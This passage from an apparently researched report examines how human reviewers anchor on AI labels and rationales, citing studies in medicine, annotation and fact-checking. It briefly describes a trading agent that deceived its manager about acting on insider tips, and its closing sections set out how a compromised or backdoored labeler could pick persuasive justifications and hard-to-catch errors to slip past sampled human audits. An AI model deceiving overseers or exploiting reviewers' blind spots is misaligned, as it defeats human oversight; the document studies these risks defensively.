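Among the crowdworkers who tagged conversations, GPT-4's F1 score rose from .47 to .79. The average precision and recall that Choi and colleagues report imply a similar rise among the experts, from about .50 to about .75. The comparison is rough because the topics and methods differ and there were only four experts, but expertise doesn't seem to have given much protection. There were no reference labels for either group, so some of the rise may reflect better labeling.

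The experts also worked much faster with GPT-4's labels, averaging 225 words a minute compared with 96.4 without them, an increase of 133.5%. These averages leave out one expert who was interrupted and was faster without the labels. With all four experts included, the increase is about 64%. One expert went through a labeled transcript at 330 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

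An earlier stage of the experiment shows that experts can miss topics when they start from a model's list. Two of the experts started with 22 topics suggested by GPT-4 and mostly merged or deleted them, ending with 12. The other two started from nothing and listed 27. The final list of 20, which all four agreed on, included five topics that were entirely absent from GPT-4's suggestions, such as policing and surveillance. Different people made the two lists, so personal style may explain some of the difference.

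### What expertise buys

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without eliminating it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. When the AI gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% while the physicians' held steady, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Medical students, who had the knowledge but less practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

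Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before they had formed their own. So experts' knowledge seems to help more when they use it before they see the suggestion. The knowledge also has to be relevant to the error. Someone who has spent 15 years reading mammograms is a beginner at applying a chatbot company's rules on medical advice. The crowdworkers in the emissions experiment went wrong mostly where they misunderstood the rules.

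Experts who resist wrong suggestions may also reject correct ones. Medical Economics reports that highly trained people, including physicians, are the most likely to override algorithms. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts.

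Experts could also lose some of their advantage as they use AI tools. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies afterwards. The study only compared results before and after the tool's introduction, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If the endoscopists did lose skill, a project that relies on specialists to catch a model's errors would have a reason to keep giving them some items without the model's labels.

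Wrong advice may mislead experts even when they don't think it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. This fits the experience of survey offices.

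### How far diagnosis resembles label review

Checking a suggested BI-RADS category for a mammogram is much like checking a "safe" label on a chatbot's answer. In both tasks, a person looks at an item and a suggested label, then decides whether to accept the label. The tasks differ mainly in stakes, training and time.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. A radiologist who misses a cancer at work may harm a patient and have to answer for it, while a label reviewer's mistake usually goes unnoticed in a dataset. But the experiments put no patients at risk, so in this respect their participants were closer to label reviewers than to doctors on duty.

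Experts may spend more or less time per item than non-experts. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than most label reviewers get. The mammography readers in the Nottingham study took a median of 25 to 34 seconds when using the tool, less than the roughly 55 seconds that crowdworkers spent on each emissions table.

Training is probably the most important difference between doctors and label reviewers. Doctors spend years learning to judge cases without a suggested answer, while a reviewer may have had only a page of instructions. The exact percentages from medicine can't be assumed to hold for labeling, where the items and the machine's errors are different. But wrong suggestions misled radiologists who had far more training, so ordinary reviewers are probably susceptible too on difficult items.

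## What does a human check prove if the reviewer saw the label first?

Even specialists follow some wrong suggestions, so a project that audits its AI labeler by showing reviewers the labels will miss some errors. The project can still learn something from the audit, but how much depends on the share of errors its reviewers catch, which most projects don't know.

### What the audit measures

Let e be the AI labeler's true error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate and o their overcorrection rate. Reviewers reject a share c of the wrong labels and a share o of the correct ones, so

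share of labels marked wrong = ec + (1 − e)o

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 labels, of which 500 are wrong, so the true error rate is 5%. They catch 40% of the errors and never reject a correct label. They therefore reject 200 labels, and the project reports an error rate of 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

The formula can also be written as o + e(c − o). The reported rate is o when the labeler makes no mistakes, and each percentage point of true error adds only c − o points. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct labels, a labeler with a true error rate of 5% has a reported rate of 6.75%, and one with a true error rate of 10% has a reported rate of 8.5%. The second labeler makes twice as many mistakes, but its reported rate is only 1.75 percentage points higher.

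A team might hope that the audit at least ranks two models correctly. That works only if reviewers catch the same share of each model's errors. Suppose the old model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, while the new one is wrong 6% of the time but more plausibly, so that they catch 25%. With no overcorrection, the old model scores 2% and the new one 1.5%, so the worse model looks better. Catch rates in the emissions experiment ranged from 31% to 82% depending on the kind of error, so a gap of this size is realistic. (A team that has measured its reviewers' catch rate can correct for it.)

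With the same numbers, each label has a 5% chance of being wrong before review. Reviewers approve 9,800 labels, 300 of them wrong, so an approved label still has a 3.1% chance of being wrong. If they had caught 90% of the errors, the chance would be 0.5%. The strength of an approval as evidence is the ratio (1 − o) ÷ (1 − c), which is how many times more likely a reviewer is to approve a correct label than a wrong one. The ratio is about 1.7 for these reviewers and would be 10 if they caught 90% of the errors. For a reviewer who approves everything, it is 1, so approval is no evidence that a label is correct.

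### Why more reviewers may not help

One common remedy is to have several people check each label and to reject it if any of them objects. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the errors. If seeing the label leads all three to miss the same errors, they jointly miss 30%, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed. The rule also rejects more correct labels. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of them, the three together reject about 14%.

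Real reviewers probably fall in between. Suppose that 20% of the wrong labels are so plausible that nobody objects to them, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the others. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the same 20.2%, and adding more reviewers could not bring that below 20%. Reviewers would share some mistakes even if they couldn't see the labels, because hard items also fool people who work alone, but showing everyone the same answer gives them another reason to make the same mistake.

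When reviewers' mistakes are correlated, the reviewers also agree more often without being more accurate. If two reviewers each catch 70% of wrong labels independently, they both catch 49% and both miss 9%, so they agree on 58%. If they miss exactly the same labels, they agree on every wrong label, but each still catches 70%.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites an early case from the Penn Treebank. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of parts of speech when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The treebank's builders found that correction also gave more accurate labels, but Berzak and colleagues found the opposite when they tested this with five trained students at MIT.

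For each of 360 sentences, one student marked up the grammar from scratch and a second reviewed that work. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, a program that analyzes grammar. A fifth student ranked the three versions wherever they differed, without knowing where each came from. These judges preferred the version made from scratch 57% to 64% of the time. The preference rose to 74% to 85% when a student had approved something that only one of the parsers proposed. It was close to even when both parsers had proposed the same thing.

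The comparison somewhat favors the from-scratch version, because two people had worked on it and only one had worked on each of the others.

### Do people who see a model's answers repeat its mistakes?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much people's mistakes overlap with a model's, with and without its help. The study used 3,957 items with known answers from eight datasets. Some items asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, others asked whether a household robot should refuse an order, and the rest tested facts or reasoning. The researchers analyzed 35,613 judgments from 416 of the online workers they recruited. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

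In one condition, people worked without assistance. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. Both kinds of assistance differ slightly from label-visible review, where people see a single label.

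Shi and colleagues define two quantities that overall accuracy hides. Opportunity is the share of all items on which the committee is right and the model is wrong, so using the human answer would fix a mistake. Risk is the share on which the committee is wrong and the model is right, so using the human answer would introduce one. They also report the committee's accuracy separately for items the model got wrong and items it got right. Here are the results against Sonnet's own answers, where "about" marks a figure calculated from the published ones:

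| | Unassisted | Candidate answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Committee accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Committee accuracy where the model was right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | about 7% |
| Risk | 15.5% | about 11% |

Overall accuracy barely changed when the committees saw candidate answers, but they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, and the unassisted committee was right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0% of items. With the committees that saw candidate answers, that figure would have been only about 72%.

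The overlap in errors shows the same thing. If the committee's mistakes were independent of Sonnet's, both would be wrong on about 13% of items. Both were wrong on 22% when people worked unassisted and on about 28% when people saw the candidates.

Gemini's subtasks raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong. A team that judged this kind of help by overall accuracy would adopt it and lose about two fifths of the corrections its reviewers had been making.

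On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They did better with help on the safe plans, so the help made them more permissive overall.

When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on items about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they must have found its first choice more convincing for some other reason.

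One example looks like strong automation bias. A trading agent bought shares after insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The reference label was "not deceptive" because the message disclosed the tips. That label is debatable, but all three unassisted people agreed with it. All three who saw the candidates answered "deceptive", though less confidently than the unassisted group. They seem to have had doubts and gone along with the model anyway.

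Shi and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as estimates of the assistance's effect. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. Only 11 people judged the robot items unassisted, compared with 21 who saw candidates and 43 who got subtasks. The comparison also uses answers the models gave separately, which were not always the advice people saw. On two of the factual datasets, the models could search the web when giving those answers but not when assisting people.

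The team also found that unequal committee sizes can distort such a comparison. On one factual dataset, older data gave the unassisted condition about seven answers per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. The unassisted committees looked better simply because more people were voting, so the team had to remove the older answers.

Even so, weaker raters in the assisted conditions are an unlikely explanation for the pattern. Weaker raters should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong, but the assisted raters did better where it was right. I am less confident about the exact size of the drop, which varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when fairness requires treating groups differently, while candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

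The unassisted committees were slightly less accurate than Sonnet, but they were a better check on it than a second model. The correlation in correctness was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between the models and people. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI labeler on average can therefore still be worth paying, if the reviewer makes different mistakes.

### When people edit relevance labels

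A project may gain little from paying reviewers who mostly repeat the model's errors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search-system evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST. The study compared ways to label how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. These labels determine how the competing search systems rank, and 19 teams had submitted 77 sets of results.

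NIST's assessors labeled 27 topics entirely by hand. For another 29, a GPT-4o-based tool called UMBRELA first removed the passages it labeled irrelevant, and the assessors labeled the rest without seeing its grades. For 30 more, the tool filtered passages the same way, but the assessors could see and change its grades. The tool also labeled all 301 topics on its own.

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. On the topics labeled by hand, the tool's labels produced nearly the same ranking of systems as the human labels, with a tau of 0.890. Rankings based on edited labels were no closer to the fully manual ranking than those based on the tool's own labels. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that keeping people in the loop did "not bring obvious tangible benefits" to justify its cost.

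The editing may still have been useful. The tool may have ranked whole systems so well that people had little to add, since many of its mistakes on single passages cancel out across topics. The assessors did change many labels, moving 182 passages down from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant" and 75 up from "related" to "perfectly relevant". But they never saw the passages the tool had removed, so they could not correct any mistakes there.

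Results for individual topics suggest anchoring. The average rank correlation (tau) between rankings based on the tool's labels and those based on the assessors' labels was 0.553 when people worked entirely by hand, 0.616 when the tool only removed passages, and 0.718 when they also saw its grades. The middle condition is a useful control because those assessors had a similarly reduced set of passages but saw no grades. However, each condition used different topics. No two people labeled the same topic independently either, so we don't know how closely two assessors would have agreed.

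A companion study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), complicates these results. Human judges and GPT-4o decided whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. Their labels matched 56% of the time when the judges worked from scratch and 72% when they could see GPT-4o's label, but the two conditions again used different topics.

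Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disagreements to another person, who judged them from scratch. That person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge, even when the original judge had seen and overruled GPT-4o's label (52% against 37%). The original judges had sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. So a rejection doesn't prove that a label was wrong, and o in the audit formula can be well above zero. Because the recheck covered only disagreements, it doesn't show how many wrong labels the judges had approved.

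### Using reviewed labels to validate the same judge

The problem gets worse when a project uses its reviewed labels to tune or test the AI judge that produced them. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which people correct a judge's scores and developers add the corrections to its prompt as examples. If the original scores anchored the reviewers, the corrections meant to remove the judge's bias feed it back to the judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls this anchoring of reviewers the "Rubber-Stamp Effect".

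In the example of 10,000 labels, reviewers fixed 200 errors and approved 300. Suppose the project now treats the reviewed set as its reference labels:

- The original judge matches 9,800 of them and scores 98%, though its true accuracy is 95%.
- A judge tuned to reproduce the reviewed set exactly scores 100%, though its true accuracy is 97%.
- A perfect judge scores 97%, because it disagrees with the 300 wrong labels that reviewers approved.

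Tuning improved the judge from 95% to 97%, but the project can no longer measure the remaining errors, and it would choose the tuned judge over the perfect one. A second round of review would probably go worse than the first, because reviewers have already accepted those errors.

Berzak and colleagues showed this distortion with their two parsers. They scored each parser against three sets of reference labels for the same sentences, counting a word as correct if the parser identified both the word it depends on and the relation between them:

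| How people made the reference labels | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| By correcting the Turbo parser's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| By correcting the RBG parser's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score almost the same on labels made from scratch, but each clearly outscores the other on labels corrected from its own output. Each also scores slightly higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on labels made from scratch, presumably because the two share some errors. Testing a judge on labels corrected from a different model's output would therefore reduce the distortion without removing it. These students had months of experience, and they had to delete a mark beside each word they approved in full, a step meant to prevent passive approval.

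This matters even when the reviewed labels aren't fed back into the judge. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, the team went back to showing its two annotators the model's emotion labels after a short blind trial. It then reported agreement of about 0.82 and 0.80 between the model and each annotator, and 0.79 between the annotators. The team took this as strong alignment with human judgment and trained smaller models on the model's labels. Anchoring would make two people agree with a model slightly more than with each other, but so would a model that was more consistent than either of them. Agreement in the blind trial was also only slightly lower. The labels may well have been good, but these scores can't establish that.

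A judge's errors can also spread to the systems it evaluates, as developers learn to produce what it rewards. Dietz and colleagues simulated this by using UMBRELA to reorder the results of 60 search systems from the same TREC evaluation. The reordering improved the results by human standards. But when they also used UMBRELA's labels to score the results, 12 systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human labels gave the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes a real entry built to show that such scoring could be manipulated. It ranked fifth under automatic scoring and 28th under manual assessment.

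The manual labels could expose these gaps because the assessors who made them had not seen UMBRELA's grades. If the only human labels had been edited versions of those grades, the gaps would probably have looked smaller.

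## Does showing the machine's reasoning help reviewers find its errors?

Most AI labelers can explain their labels, so a project that shows reviewers the label can also show them the rationale. This may help reviewers notice bad reasoning and reject the label that rests on it, but a plausible rationale may also make a wrong label look sound. In the wasp nest example, the rationale mentioned the shop-bought spray and the warning about children but left out the petrol. A reviewer who had read the whole answer might notice the omission, but a hurried reviewer would see only a sensible reason to approve the label.

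A language model's explanation gives reasons why an answer is correct, but these may not be the reasons the model produced it, as *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out. A reviewer could therefore find nothing wrong with the rationale even if the model had more or less guessed the label.

### Ten ways to check a fact

In the most detailed test, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked online workers whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. They also trained a second model to check the same sentences. This model split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted the evidence it found, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Specially trained raters supplied reference labels for 1,918 sentences.

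The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help. Its confidence score was based on how often it reached the same verdict when it checked a sentence repeatedly. On the 280 sentences where the score was 62% or lower, the model was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. Jain and colleagues concentrated on these sentences, where human checking could help most.

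The study compared ten groups of about 72 workers each. One group had no assistance. Eight groups saw some or all of the model's output, from search results alone to the full set of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. All workers could search the web, and the assisted groups read warnings that the model's output might mislead them.

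Here are three of the groups, with "about" marking a figure calculated from the published ones:

| What the workers saw | Correct where the model was right | Correct where the model was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The evidence helped where the model was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Reasoning shown together with a verdict helped most where the model was right, but it also did the most damage where the model was wrong. Adding the confidence score to the full output produced much the same pattern. Search results alone and the debate made no significant difference in either case. (The model had no training in arguing both sides, and the debate doubled the amount of text, so workers may simply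 have ignored it.)

If we count every answer that differs from the model's verdict as a rejection, the signal detection measure d′ is about 0.9 without assistance, 1.2 with the evidence and 1.0 with the full output. So the evidence made people somewhat better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, while the full output mostly made them more willing to agree with the model.

The way the system chose its rationales may have contributed. For each sentence, it displayed whichever of the many outputs supporting the majority verdict scored highest with a reward model trained on human preferences. Workers therefore saw the version people were predicted to like best, which may also have been the most convincing version of a wrong argument.

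Showing reviewers only the model's reasoning or only its verdict did not significantly lower their accuracy on cases the model got wrong. Showing the verdict with either reasoning or a confidence score clearly did. But the groups were small, so reasoning or a verdict alone may also have caused harm that went undetected.

The benefit of showing evidence is also less certain than it looks in the table. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = .023), and one such result among nine comparisons could be chance. Its advantage over most of the other forms was not significant. The harm from showing the full output is much better supported, with p-values below .001.

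### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues also tested keeping the model's verdict when its confidence was high and having people decide the rest by majority vote. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3% when people worked unassisted, and accuracy reached 91.3% when they saw the evidence.

The last two points may be partly due to practice. The unassisted votes came from the study's first wave, while the evidence-assisted votes came from a later wave open to everyone who had already taken part. The team also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences it used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

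A third wave compared the conditions again, this time simultaneously and with more experienced workers. On the low-confidence sentences, unassisted workers now got 74.1% right, slightly more than the earlier group had got with evidence. Evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and the combined system scored 90.5% with it and 90.3% without. Sending doubtful cases to people still improved the system's accuracy. Workers who saw the full output with the confidence score did worse than unassisted workers, at 70.0%.

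This arrangement also leaves the model's high-confidence mistakes uncorrected. By subtraction, about 125 of the roughly 170 errors remaining in the best version were in sentences that no worker reviewed. Even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

### Why explanations often produce agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had crowdworkers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. The whole project had 1,626 participants. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

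None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence score alone. On the beer reviews, people got 89% right with the confidence score and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Explanations tended to make people accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by a person did no better.

Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations seemed to improve decisions, but the AI was usually much more accurate than its users. Anything that persuaded those users to agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it did not improve their understanding.

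The book reviews were a partial exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people working alone found easy to judge. Participants also learned after every item whether they had been right, which label reviewers rarely do. They may have seen the AI make obvious errors and started to trust it less.

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it accompanies. In their experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, which gave its answers either with or without an explanation. The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

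Fact-checkers in an experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help at all. Each group had 16 people, who judged 20 claims each:

| What people saw with the claim | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
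| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Adding the explanation to the passages lowered accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 54% to 43%. Similarly, the full output had done more harm than evidence in the DeepMind study. Showing arguments for both sides removed most of the harm but lowered accuracy on claims where ChatGPT was right. The experiment had no group that saw only the verdict, so some of the fall to 35% may come from the verdict rather than the explanation.

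Explanations can save a project money by making review faster. People took about one minute per claim with ChatGPT's explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 74% and 73% respectively.

One reason explanations do harm may be that people read them instead of the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims and let them open two evidence documents for each. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one.

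Even so, the explanations did not significantly change how often people used a wrong verdict. The rate was 35.5% without an explanation, 39.5% with one that justified the verdict and 32.1% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. The evidence was short and one click away. People could also choose "do more research" instead of using the verdict, so they could turn it down without settling the claim themselves. This made caution easier for them than for a reviewer who must approve or reject.

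### When a rationale does expose the error

People sometimes catch a mistake from the explanation alone. When participants in the ChatGPT experiment overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). In one example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that supported it. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when it had no explanation.

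However, only three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those questions may have differed in other ways. The ChatGPT explanations came from GPT-3.5 in 2023. Newer models probably produce fewer obvious contradictions, which would give reviewers fewer clues of this kind.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make the best case for explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and follow the AI when checking takes too much effort. On this view, many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the original task. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

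Researchers tested whether showing an AI's reasoning reduces over-reliance in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting had no clear effect on over-reliance in small and medium mazes, which people could solve more easily themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze was hard but following the highlighted path was easy.

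Writing out the same path as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation. When the researchers changed the path's color from the point where it crossed a wall onward, nobody followed the wrong advice, though only 15 people saw that version.

A maze is an unusually favorable case because a wrong path always contains a visible error. In the wasp nest example, the rationale contains no false statement, and the reviewer can find the problem only in the part of the answer that the rationale omits. A rationale that quoted every potentially dangerous instruction would be more like the highlighted path in the maze, but the reviewer would still have to trust that the list was complete.

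Easier checking doesn't fully explain the DeepMind results either, because evidence was among the slowest forms of assistance and still worked better than the full output. A simpler explanation may be that people who see evidence without a verdict have to reach their own, so they can't save effort by agreeing with the machine.

Bonuses also had different effects in the two projects. Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze reduced over-reliance. Jain and colleagues' offer to double workers' hourly pay if they got at least 80% right did not reduce over-reliance on the full output. Unassisted workers' accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong did rise, from about 61% to 67%, so the bonus seems to have encouraged some extra effort. Perhaps it didn't help workers who saw the full output because checking a persuasive argument about a fact is harder than following a line through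 a maze.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A more recent experiment seems at first to favor detailed reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without GPT-4. The others saw its output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

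Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow the model.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the single diagnosis, so the reasoning neither made the errors more persuasive nor helped radiologists catch more of them. The rate was much higher with the list, at 80.0%, perhaps because people who see five options tend to stop looking for a sixth.

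GPT-4 also made different errors in the three formats. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% when it gave a list (counting only its first choice). The 30.4% figure is therefore based on only four cases, which were not all the same as the cases behind the other two figures.

When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. That analysis drops the cases where the format mattered most to the model's answer, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favored the reasoning. But some of the 12.2-point advantage probably came from the model giving better advice rather than from reviewers checking it better.

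### Length, stated confidence and fluency

A rationale's style can also influence reviewers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers varied whether the explanation was long, short or missing, and whether the answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

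Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, not much longer than many rationales in labeling projects.

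The statement of confidence also had a strong effect. People trusted answers that began "I am sure" more than those that began "I am not sure". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages (2025)* reports a similar preference in several languages. Participants saw a geography question and only the opening words of a reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use the reply or look the answer up later. They relied more on replies with strong wording than on those with weak or moderate wording.

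Responding to stated confidence is reasonable if the confidence is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. People were then better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

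Showing reviewers a low confidence score doesn't reliably protect them from the model's errors. In the DeepMind study, the model's scores on the 280 doubtful sentences were all 62% or lower and reasonably well calibrated. On the sentences the model got wrong, workers who saw its verdict and score still did significantly worse than unassisted workers. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect, but the two results were close enough that the difference may be due to chance.

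There is less evidence on fluency. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may treat fluent writing as a sign of expertise, but none of the experiments described here, including theirs, varied fluency. Even the results on length are hard to interpret, because a longer explanation usually contains more reasons as well as more words. A direct test of fluency would give reviewers the same reasons in polished and clumsy versions and compare how often they catch errors. Without such a test, a project can't assume that plainer rationales would make its reviewers more careful.

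## Can a compromised labeler persuade reviewers with its justifications?

A compromised labeler gives labels that serve an aim its users don't share. For example, it might mark one company's chatbot as safe more often than it should. An attacker may have tampered with its training data or instructions, or its training may have gone wrong by accident.

An honest labeler's rationale can reveal its mistake, as when ChatGPT contradicted itself. A compromised labeler can choose reasons that support the wrong label, so its rationale may contain no such clue.

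A compromised labeler can also make the kinds of errors that reviewers are worst at catching. The crowdworkers who checked emissions figures were much worse at catching figures that broke the task's rules than typing errors, so their average catch rate would greatly overstate how often they would catch a labeler's errors if all of those errors involved the rules.

A compromised labeler may not need many errors. Suppose that 100 of 50,000 labels are corrupt and reviewers check a random 500. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of the corrupt labels. If reviewers catch 60% of the wrong labels they see, they have a 45% chance of rejecting at least one corrupt label. If persuasive justifications cut their catch rate to 30%, that chance falls to 26%. Even if reviewers reject one corrupt label, it would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

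### What the labeler controls

How much a compromised labeler can influence reviewers depends on how much of their screen it fills. A project can take most of this out of its hands:

| What comes from the labeler | Risk | What the project can do |
|---|---|---|
| Label | It anchors the reviewer | Hide it until the reviewer has answered |
| Rationale | It can argue for any label | Hide it, or check its claims first |
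| Confidence score | It can be high on wrong labels | Replace it with the labeler's accuracy on items with known answers |
| Selected evidence | It can omit the passage that matters | Show the whole item and have another system look for evidence |
| Choice of items to review | Wrong labels may never reach a person | Draw a random sample |

If a project sends reviewers only the items on which the labeler's verdict varies between runs, as the DeepMind study did, they would never see an item on which a compromised labeler always gave the same wrong verdict. The labeler's consistency would count as high confidence.

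### Deceptive explanations for news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people in the US rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while the rest also saw an explanation. Roughly half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling a true headline false or a false one true. GPT-3 wrote the explanations, and the researchers filtered them for quality and checked their facts and logic.

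The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), reports 1,192 participants, but about half of them rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The published version includes only the headline results, which are the same in both versions.

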